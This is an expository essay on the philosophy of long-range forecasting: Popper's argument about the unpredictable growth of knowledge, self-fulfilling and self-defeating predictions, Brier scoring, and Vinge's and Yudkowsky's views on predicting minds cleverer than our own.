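# Forecasting a radically changed future, and forecasts that change what they predict

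## Two doubts about forecasting a very different future

A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely it is to happen. Meteorologists forecast rain, economists forecast prices, and governments plan pensions and power stations using forecasts that cover decades. Philosophers and social scientists have raised two doubts about forecasting, both of which matter most when the future differs greatly from the present. The first is that people cannot foresee a radically changed future, because it depends on knowledge, choices and minds that do not yet exist. The second is that people may act differently after hearing a forecast, which can make the forecast false or true.

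### Opacity

Someone in 1900 could sensibly have expected messages to travel faster and more cheaply over the coming century, since the telegraph and telephone had already started that trend. But nobody then could have forecast the World Wide Web in detail, as a collection of linked pages, each with its own address, open to anyone with a connected computer. Anyone who described it in enough detail to be useful would already have had the idea, which Tim Berners-Lee had in 1989. The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on this kind of case.

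Radical change is change so large that the categories people use in today's forecasts may no longer fit. Forecasters may then struggle to ask the right questions, as well as to answer them. A forecaster in 1900 who wanted to know about shopping in 2000 might have guessed at the number of shops or the size of the mail-order trade. She could not have forecast the share of sales made through websites, because no one had yet conceived of a website. Opacity is the claim that some features of the future cannot be foreseen with any method available now.

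That is a stronger claim than saying that forecasting is hard. Rain a month ahead is hard to forecast, but better instruments and faster computers help. If a feature of the future is opaque, measuring the present better would not reveal it. The claim covers only some features, however. The forecaster of 1900 could still have given a reasonable range for the population of France.

### Publication

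The standard example of the doubt about publication comes from the philosopher Roger Buck (1963). *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) still begins with it. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast, and so many of them switch land to other uses that the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. The economist may have made no mistake about soil, weather or demand, and the forecast would have come true if it had not been published.

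Buck's case depends on who hears the forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private from public predictions in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the same problem in machine learning. A forecast is public if people able to affect the outcome learn of it, and private if none of them do. The distinction doesn't depend on secrecy. A wheat forecast in an astronomy newsletter that no grower reads is private in this sense, while a confidential memo to the minister who buys the national grain reserve is public.

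A forecast is reflexive (or "performative", in machine-learning papers) if publishing it changes the outcome or its probability. It is self-defeating if publishing it makes it false or makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it true or makes the event more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

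These definitions cover changes in probability as well as changes from true to false. Suppose the chance of a wheat glut is 80% if growers hear no forecast, but drops to 30% once they read "80% chance of a glut" in the newspaper. The forecast has defeated itself, even if the glut happens anyway. A reaction function, written R, gives the outcome, or its probability, for each forecast that someone might publish. In this example, R(80%) = 30%.

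If the economist allows for this reaction and publishes 30% instead, growers have less reason to switch crops, so they sow more wheat and the chance of a glut rises again, perhaps to 75%. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a 1965 reply to Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani describe this regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible, because people's reactions falsify each adjusted forecast in turn.

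Philosophers disagree about which predictions count as "reflexive". On the most popular account, which Harel traces to a 1973 paper by George Romanos, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel objects with the example of a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in open journals in his field. The scholar publishes the prediction in one of those journals, and the added article makes the prediction exactly right, though nobody has believed it or acted on it. Harel therefore reserves his own term, "reactivity", for cases in which agents respond to a belief that the prediction gave them. The wider definition is safer for someone who only wants to know whether a forecast will still be accurate after publication, because it includes cases like the scholar's, where publication alone changed the count. Harel also argues that a forecast is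 reflexive only in relation to a particular audience, which holds on both definitions. The same wheat forecast can make itself false among growers who trust the economist and have no effect among growers who ignore him.

### Measuring success

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. One test of such forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

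The Brier score is calculated separately for each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who states 70% for an event that then occurs scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not occur, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every forecast.

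Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on seven days out of ten, a forecaster who says 70% every morning is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Her average Brier score is 0.21, while a colleague who knew each day's weather for certain would score 0.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the score to expect is

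q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating what she believes. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The argument assumes that the announced p does not affect q, but in the wheat market it does. With the invented figures above, an economist who states 80% in private can expect a score of 0.16. If the newspaper prints the same forecast and the chance of a glut falls to 30%, the expected score is 0.46, which is worse than answering 50% to everything, even though the economist knows just as much about wheat.

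### Morgenstern and Merton

The doubt about publishing forecasts entered economics when commercial forecasters were most confident. After the crisis of 1907, as Lenel, Köster and Fritsche recount in *Futures Past* (2020), forecasting services multiplied in the United States. The Harvard barometer, established in 1919, stood out because its method looked technical, and it inspired similar services in Europe, Australia and South America. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who had spent time at Harvard, published a thesis in 1928 that rejected such forecasting.

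Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of these early forecasters, reports two objections in the thesis. Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that the Harvard group drew as curves. He also thought that better curves would not help, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is on a train to Dover and can get off early, at Canterbury. If he expects Moriarty to wait at Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out too. Morgenstern added that an economy has far more than two players, which makes the problem worse. He and the mathematician John von Neumann used the example again in their 1944 book,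 which founded game theory.

A year after the thesis appeared, the forecasting services failed to foresee the crash of October 1929, and the Harvard service closed in the aftermath of the Depression. This damaged the reputation of forecasting, but it is poor evidence for Morgenstern's second objection, because the services had published no forecast of the crash for people to react to. The wheat economist's glut, by contrast, failed to come because growers had heard the forecast. According to Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, the Harvard group had quietly moved away from its index in the early 1920s and based its forecasts on the plans and expectations of manufacturers and bankers. That method does bear on Morgenstern's objection, since those manufacturers and bankers could read the forecasts and change their plans.

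Still, Morgenstern's "any" is too strong. In *The Trouble with Sunspots*, a review of Friedman's book in strategy+business, Oldfield summarises the argument with a condition: the audience must trust the forecast. The audience must also have the means and a reason to act against it, and the visitor on the video platform has no such reason. Grunberg, Modigliani and the economist Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that, under certain conditions, some forecast stays true even after everyone has reacted to it.

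The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about both ways a prediction can affect its own outcome. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), he described in general terms what he later called the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes how people behave. His 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, is about the opposite case and gave it its name.

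Its central example is a run in 1932 on the Last National Bank, which is solvent and flourishing. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to join the queue, and within two days the rumour is true. The Oxford handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out that the bank is fictitious, although hundreds of real banks failed in those years. Merton chiefly wanted to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, giving as their reason that Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few jobs except the ones that strikes had opened, and so led to the strikebreaking that the unionists cited. As evidence that the exclusion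 came first, Merton observes that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted Black workers, though he gives no figures.

Merton's definition is narrower than the one above, requiring that the prophecy start out false. He insisted on this because the person who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along, and he calls the result a "reign of error". Anyone who checks only whether the prediction matched the outcome will credit that person with foresight.

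### How the doubts differ and where they meet

Either doubt can arise without the other. Opacity concerns what anyone can know, so it would remain even if the forecaster kept the forecast secret. The doubt about publication concerns what happens when someone announces a forecast, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew everything there was to know about the world beforehand. Buck's economist could foresee the glut well enough but could not publish the forecast without spoiling it. Someone in 1900 who tried to describe the communications of 2000 in a sealed letter would have failed even if nobody read it. The return of Halley's comet, which Merton uses as his contrast, raises neither problem, because astronomers can calculate the orbit and publishing their forecast does not change it.

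Both doubts apply when a warning prompts an invention that nobody could foresee. Suppose the economist forecasts a wheat shortage twenty years ahead. A careful forecaster can estimate the size of some responses, such as more planting and larger stocks. But the warning may also lead a plant breeder to work on a problem she would otherwise have left alone, and she may develop a crop that nobody had imagined when the forecast appeared. The economist needs the reaction function, R, to allow for the effect of publication, but one of the reactions is an idea that does not exist yet, so the opacity about inventions extends to R. Forecasts of radical change face this problem more than most because they look far enough ahead to leave time for new ideas, and because many of them are warnings, which people issue in the hope that somebody will respond.

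Someone making such a forecast, or deciding how far to believe one, can first ask whether the question can be forecast at all, including in the special case of a world shaped by minds cleverer than our own. If it can, the record of earlier long-range forecasts is a guide to how much confidence to state. The next step is to estimate whether publication will change the outcome and, if it will, to look for a fixed point, a forecast P for which R(P) = P. If that search fails or the result would do harm, the forecaster can instead publish a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if people take a given action, or a scenario, which describes one possible future in detail without necessarily calling it likely. The forecaster can also publish nothing. The last step is scoring, which has to allow for the chance that the forecast changed the outcome it is scored against. AI 2027, a 2025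 scenario of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence, uses all of these steps.

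## Deciding whether a question can be forecast at all

Some questions about the future may be impossible to answer now. Karl Popper made the argument for this that later writers most often defend or attack. It appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against "historicism", his name for the idea that social scientists should predict the course of history by discovering its laws or trends. Marxism was his main example. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, Popper thought the book itself had only shown historicism to be a poor method. In the preface he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone.

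### Popper's argument

The argument has two premises:

1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

Popper concludes that nobody can predict the course of human history. If he is right, historicists are attempting the impossible, because no science of history could predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses.

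*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not account for later advances in farming and birth control.

Popper wrote that he had ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as they may be "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". Economists, for instance, could still predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of an economist who knows the state of the American economy in January 2016 and predicts how much it will grow in the year after a particular tax cut. The same economist could not predict the tax cut's effects over fifty years with any confidence, because people will learn a great deal in that time that affects the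 outcome.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this premise convincing because people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. He accepted that this reasoning was not a proof, and he offered one elsewhere.

### Predicting one's own results

The proof grew out of a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", and Popper published a full version in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He was arguing against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought an intelligence that knew every law of physics and the position and velocity of every particle could calculate the whole future. Popper asked what would happen if this intelligence were a physical machine inside the world it was predicting.

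Suppose a machine has to predict what it will print at noon tomorrow. It needs a complete description of its present state, but storing the description changes that state, so the description is immediately out of date. Even if the machine could avoid this problem, it would have to simulate every step it was going to take, including the steps of the simulation, so it would not reach the noon result before noon. Popper thought the same was true of any group of predictors who share their results, such as a community of scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he inferred from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

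Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a simpler version, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A computer with unlimited calculating power and a complete description of the laws of nature has to predict whether a blue bulb or a red bulb will light at noon. At 11:59 it must press a button to predict blue or leave the button alone to predict red. A circuit detects the answer and lights the other bulb. The computer will always be wrong, even though nothing in its world happens by chance and it has a complete description of the circuit. Here R(blue) = red and R(red) = blue, so there is no fixed point.

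Takács reports a dispute over what this puzzle proves. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that it arises only when the predictor is part of the same world as the system, the system learns of the prediction, and the system is set up to do the opposite. An outside observer who wrote "blue" in a sealed notebook could be right. On this view, the puzzle is an extreme case of the doubt about publication and doesn't show that the future is unpredictable.

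Gijsbers replied in 2023 that secrecy may not be enough. Suppose an outside observer uses a computer program to predict what people will do, and one of those people has a copy. She can run it on herself and do the opposite of whatever it predicts, so the observer's forecast fails even if the observer tells nobody. Gijsbers compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rummens answered in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that Turing's result does not underlie every case of the paradox. Either way, wheat growers who have the economist's model and data can work out the forecast for themselves, so the economist can't keep it private by staying silent.

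Takács sides with Gijsbers, and adds that people who predict their own decisions cannot keep the prediction from themselves. She adapts an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. In it, Peter's brain works like clockwork, and a computer uses a full description of it to predict what he will decide. Reading the prediction on the screen changes Peter's brain, so the description the computer used is no longer accurate. A new prediction that allowed for this change would change his brain again when he read it.

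These arguments establish that no predictor inside the world can be right about everything, but it may still be right about particular things. Peter may read that he will have coffee at eleven and then have it. Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, goes further and concludes that the puzzle shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. Scientists are not usually trying to disprove forecasts of their own discoveries. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper held that it is impossible to "completely predict" the growth of knowledge from within the world. A forecaster does not need complete prediction to judge whether researchers will find a vaccine within twenty years.

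### Forecasting a discovery without making it

Popper's informal support for the premise has a different weakness. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, it is true only because he defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later but do not know now. The definition does not show that there will be any such knowledge. A professor might tell a class, "You won't know some of the answers on this exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know." The reason is true, but a student may still know every answer.

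This objection shows that the point has not been proved by logic, but it makes little difference to forecasters. The same article accepts that past discoveries surprised people and that future ones probably will too. Popper's premise then rests on experience, which also shows that people can sometimes say a lot about a discovery beforehand.

Forecasters can sometimes say that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. The Mises Wire article gives the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century but didn't know how to build a set. A forecaster can often describe what an invention will do, and perhaps estimate when it will arrive, with no idea how it will work. The wording of a question therefore matters a great deal. "Will doctors be able to cure this disease by 2050?" is about a result that people can already describe, but answering "How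 will the cure work?" may require an idea that nobody has had.

Some forecasters predict things other than their own future discoveries. A teacher can predict that a pupil will discover Pythagoras' theorem next week because the teacher already knows it. A demographer who forecasts births in Brazil is part of the same world as the parents, but the number of births hardly depends on what demographers discover next. The limit on self-prediction matters most when people at the frontier of a subject try to forecast where it will go. Someone forecasting minds more capable than their own is in the pupil's position rather than the teacher's, and faces a separate barrier.

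McDonough finds an ambiguity in the premises, since one is about "human" knowledge and the other about "scientific" knowledge. He thinks this difference protects Oswald Spengler, a historian who claimed to understand the decline of civilisations by intuition. That defence is weak, because a reader cannot check Spengler's intuition before the decline arrives. But the difference also matters because history changes when existing knowledge spreads, as well as when someone discovers something new. Much of what will happen in a poor country over the next twenty years depends on how fast people there get vaccines, electricity and schooling that already exist elsewhere. Forecasters can study how fast such things have spread in other countries without predicting any new science.

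### Laws, trends and fixed limits

Popper's second argument against historicism concerns the evidence behind long-range forecasts. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated from other systems and keeps repeating the same motions, but societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that trends were useful in practice but thought they could not support unconditional predictions.

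Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that scientists forecast the climate in 2100 even though social and technological change will affect it. He thought forecasting dangers from AI was harder but not different in kind. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post in defence of Popper, replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while forecasts about technology extend trends that may stop.

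The reply is only partly right about the climate. Physical laws let scientists estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but how much people will emit depends on what they invent, buy and vote for. Scientists therefore estimate the warming separately for several possible levels of emissions. Popper's argument does not apply to those estimates, but it helps explain why it is harder to forecast which level of emissions will occur.

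The post also presents *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, as a case of mistaking trends for laws, but the conclusion it quotes is conditional. The researchers wrote that a sudden decline would become evident by 2072 if growth continued as before, and that people could change the trends and avoid it. A forecaster can use a trend this way by saying what keeps it going and what would stop it. Popper complained that historicists could not imagine their favourite trend stopping.

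Popper's own argument relies on a trend. It applies to the future only if knowledge continues to influence history, and he expects this because it has done so until now. The encyclopedia reports that Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to show that laws of history are impossible, and that Marx had not confused laws with trends.

Some limits hold whatever people discover. Past births are fixed, so a country's supply of thirty-year-old doctors in 2050 cannot exceed the number of people born there around 2020 plus those who arrive from abroad. Physical limits are similar, though they are only as certain as the physics behind them. If nothing travels faster than light, nobody can send a question to a star four light years away and get a reply in less than eight years. Such limits seldom give a precise forecast, but they can exclude a large range of answers.

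### Decisions, opponents and accidents

New knowledge is only one reason the future is hard to predict. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described four sources of unpredictability in human affairs: new concepts, decisions people have not yet made, strategic interaction, and chance.

MacIntyre's example of a new concept is set in the Stone Age. A speaker predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre took the point from Popper.

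People also cannot predict decisions they have yet to make. Someone still choosing between two jobs does not know which she will take, and if she became certain, she would have stopped choosing. Her friends may be able to predict her choice, but MacIntyre pointed out that they have undecided choices of their own. If her decision depends on what a friend does next, that friend can predict it no better than she can.

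This is a serious problem for forecasts about one person and a much smaller one for forecasts about a large group. Suppose that each of a million workers has a 1% chance of resigning next month, and that they decide independently. Nobody can say who will leave. The expected number of resignations is 10,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that, is

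√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5.

The total will therefore fall between about 9,800 and 10,200 roughly 95% of the time. The calculation fails if the workers do not decide independently. A new pension law could lead thousands of them to resign at once, and the forecaster would then have to predict a decision by a few legislators.

Strategic interaction makes prediction difficult because each side tries to outguess the other, as Holmes and Moriarty do on the way to Dover. This does not stop a forecaster from giving a probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned values to the possible results, from Moriarty's point of view: 100 if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. With these values, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 60%.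 The chance that they end up at the same station is

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 48%.

If both men choose in this way, neither gains by learning these probabilities, because he still can't know which station the other will pick on the day. MacIntyre replied to game theorists that real opponents rarely play such a well-defined game. They hide information and mislead each other, they may be playing several games at once, and an observer may not know which game they think they are in. The 48% is only as accurate as the list of options and the values used to calculate it.

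MacIntyre's example of chance is the story that Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left more of the command to Marshal Ney, who made serious mistakes. Popper took small accidents seriously because of a mathematical result by Jacques Hadamard, as the biologist John Maynard Smith explains in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. Hadamard showed that a vanishingly small difference at the start of a process can lead to a difference of any size later. More precise measurement cannot always solve this, because nobody can measure the present perfectly. Whether an accident matters still depends on the question. Napoleon's cold might have changed who won at Waterloo, but it is hard to see how it could have changed Europe's population in 1820 by much.

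MacIntyre thought that people could still predict a good deal of social life because they keep to timetables, some rates stay steady, and both nature and society contain causes that work in regular ways. A forecaster therefore has to find out which of these regularities a question depends on, and whether anything could break them.

### When there is no basis for a probability

A forecaster who admits to being unsure may still have no basis for saying how unsure. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the chances, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they can do neither. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone deciding whether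 to start an entirely new kind of business has no such record.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty included a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the position of private wealth owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters and that there was no scientific basis for calculating their probabilities.

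One reply draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in 1926 that a person's willingness to bet reveals a degree of belief. Someone who would pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if war breaks out is acting as though the chance of war is about 30%. Forecasters can therefore put a number on almost anything they can describe, but Knight's worry was about the evidence for the number. Two people could both say 30%, one after counting hundreds of similar cases and the other on a hunch, and a reader could not tell from the number which was which. Only a record of the second person's earlier forecasts could show whether their hunches deserve any trust.

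Keynes's own examples also differ in how well they can be forecast. An economist can use changes in the price of copper over many past twenty-year periods to estimate a range for the next twenty years, though the range will be wide and a new substitute for copper could make it wrong. Forecasters had no comparable set of past cases for the place of private wealth in 1970, because it depended on political changes with few precedents.

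When the future may change radically, a forecaster may also be unable to list all the possible outcomes, and evidence about the known ones cannot solve this problem. Her probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so she can include "something else" and give it, say, 15%, but she cannot divide that 15% among particular possibilities she has not thought of. She also has very little to go on in judging how likely it is that one of them will be harmful.

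### Sorting questions

None of these arguments rules out all long-range forecasting, though some of it remains in doubt even after the replies. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) considered which kinds of prediction are possible, where Popper's critique goes too far, and in what sense the study of long-run history and the distant future can be falsifiable. Falsifiability is Popper's own standard for science, and some claims about long-run history can meet it. The essay on Popper's preface quotes Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests their predictions against historical data. Such a test can expose a model's faults today, but passing it doesn't show that the model will still work after a radical change.

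*Modest predictions in history* (2009) distinguishes modest predictions from grand ones. Modest predictions pick out particular processes already under way and follow them for a fairly short time. Grand predictions extend a supposed broad pattern in history over a very long period. One of the paper's modest examples is that labour protest in China would intensify. Such a prediction may turn out false, but people can examine the causes it relies on while those causes are still operating.

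To decide how far the arguments apply to a particular question, a forecaster can ask the following, in order:

1. **Will the words still apply?** If the question uses a category that may disappear, the forecaster should reword it in terms more likely to survive, or allow "the category no longer applies" as an answer.
2. **Would a correct answer contain the new idea itself?** If so, the arguments rule the question out. The forecaster can still ask whether someone will have such an idea, or what it will make possible.
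3. **Could a discovery, an unmade decision, a contest or an accident change the answer by enough to matter?** If so, the arguments weaken the forecast. The forecaster should look for steady rates, similar past cases and fixed limits, and give a range wide enough to allow for what those leave out.
4. **If not, what keeps the answer steady?** The arguments leave the question alone if a well-tested law or a fact about people already alive settles it closely enough for the purpose.

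The purpose of a forecast matters because it determines how much detail is needed, and that can decide whether the question can be forecast. An engineer who needs to know whether a town will have more than 10,000 residents in ten years may be able to ignore every plausible invention. A school planner who needs the exact number of children on each street has to account for even the decisions of individual families.

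Here is how the test works on three questions about the world in 2060.

*Could more than five billion people aged 65 or over be alive on 1 January 2060?* The question should still make sense then, since it refers only to people and dates. The answer is no, and even a perfect cure for ageing could not change it. Everyone who will be that old was born by the start of 1995, and only about four billion people alive today, half of the world's population, were born by then. The arguments do not affect this answer, but they would weaken a forecast of the exact number, because medical discoveries, wars and epidemics will affect how many of those four billion survive.

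Suppose a forecaster is asked what the most important invention of the 2050s will be and how it will work. "Most important" needs a definition, but even with one, the arguments rule the question out if the invention depends on an idea that nobody has yet had, because a full answer would have to contain that idea. The forecaster could ask instead whether, by 2060, people will be able to store a summer's solar power for the winter at a given cost. That question describes a result without requiring the method, and the forecaster can look at how quickly the cost of storage has fallen and what might stop it falling. The arguments still weaken a forecast of this kind, but they don't rule it out.

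*What will the unemployment rate be in 2060?* The category this question relies on may disappear, although the question looks like the easiest of the three to answer with a number. The unemployment rate is the share of people in the labour force who have no job and are looking for one, so it leaves out people who have stopped looking. Suppose machines do most of the work by 2060 and most adults live on payments from the state. Few people would be looking for jobs, so the rate might be 4%. It might also be 4% in a country where nearly every adult works. A forecast of 4% could therefore be correct in either world, and readers would learn almost nothing from it about which one to expect.

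The forecaster could instead ask what share of adults will get most of their income from their own work. The answer would distinguish the two worlds, though the question still assumes that people have incomes. The share also depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody has made yet, so the arguments weaken any forecast of it. If the client insists on the unemployment rate, the forecaster can estimate the chance that the rate will still measure what it measures today, and its likely values if it does. Suppose she puts that chance at 80% and, if the rate does keep its meaning, the chance that it exceeds 12% at 10%. The chance of unemployment above 12% in today's sense is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The remaining 92% includes the 20% chance that the rate will no longer measure the same thing, so it is not the chance of a rate of 12% or less in today's sense.

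## Forecasting a world shaped by minds cleverer than our own

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that once minds cleverer than people exist, everyone will be like a pupil trying to guess what the teacher will think of next. He ran into the problem while writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that he once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

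### Vinge's horizon

In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the change would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

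Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this change "a point where our models must be discarded". The cleverer minds might be computers, large networks, people closely linked to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved. He expected one of these to arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. So he thought people could forecast roughly when such minds would arrive, but not what would follow.

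His reason was that new ideas would no longer come from us. This goes further than Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge. Someone in 1900 could not have foreseen the World Wide Web but could have understood it if someone had explained it. A discovery by a much cleverer mind might make no sense to us even after it was explained.

Vinge was inconsistent about how much would be hidden. Elon University's profile of him quotes him as saying that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point", but his 1993 paper makes several guesses about what lies beyond it. He expected the new minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he listed human extinction as one possibility. He would have had no grounds for these guesses if the future were completely unknowable.

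Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and forecasters can say more about the first. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, and a forecaster could at least ask what able people would do with that much time. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be different in kind. Vinge pointed out that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. He could describe strongly superhuman minds only through analogies, such as the rise of humans among the other animals.

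### Faster progress and self-improving machines

People often confuse Vinge's claim with two others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished the three in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

One view is that technological progress is accelerating. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. This contradicts the strong form of Vinge's claim, because anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman minds, is forecasting a period that Vinge thought nobody could foresee. Vinge also held that acceleration without superhuman minds would merely produce more new technology than people could absorb.

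The other claim is that machines will improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. MIRI compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.8, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, including itself, and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the process into improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that automation will reach software first and chip production last.

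Vinge expected self-improvement too, but his doubt about forecasting doesn't depend on it. A single machine that was cleverer than everyone but never improved would raise the same difficulty if it made the important decisions. Evidence that chips are getting faster, or that machines are helping to design their successors, therefore helps us estimate when the difficulty might arise, but not how serious it would be.

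### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess illustrates the argument for Vinge's claim. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all.

Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that the weaker player still knows something. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines guessing Kasparov's next move and then guessing what a lesser grandmaster would do in the same position. Because he is a weak player, he can only guess the best move he can find, so both guesses are the same. But he still expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, the visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will get there.

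A second post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, shows that predicting a cleverer mind is different from predicting something random. Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. His forecast for the computer's move is the same as his forecast for Kasparov's on every turn, but he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but probably a good move if Kasparov does, because Kasparov chose it over all the others, including the one Yudkowsky thought best.

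To make such a prediction, the forecaster has to know what the other mind wants and have reason to think it is skilled enough to get it. The airport passenger must also believe that her friend knows the city. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that such predictions aren't mysterious, since anyone can predict that a room with its thermostat set to 20°C will stay near 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair, and it also shows how the prediction can fail, because on a very cold night the boiler may not be able to keep the room at that temperature.

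### Beyond the chessboard

Chess also has rules that settle who has won. Where no such rules exist, the forecast that a superhuman planner will succeed is useful only for the measure the planner is actually pursuing. Suppose a government asks such a planner to make the country healthier. If the planner measures success by life expectancy, a forecaster can reasonably expect life expectancy to rise. She cannot conclude that people will be less anxious or in less pain, because the planner may give anxiety and pain no weight.

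The rules of chess also limit what a program can do. A novice cannot imagine all the moves that a strong program might make, but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, he knows it will not upset the board. Nobody can list everything a health planner might do. It might change hospitals, diets or working hours, or do something no one has considered, and each would have side effects. A forecaster who knows the planner's goal still knows very little about those side effects.

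Kasparov also had a long record of winning. A forecaster would have no such record for the first mind of its kind, although she could test it on smaller tasks. And if two superhuman planners worked for rival governments, she couldn't predict which would prevail from their goals alone, just as a spectator can't predict the winner of a chess game from knowing that both grandmasters want to win.

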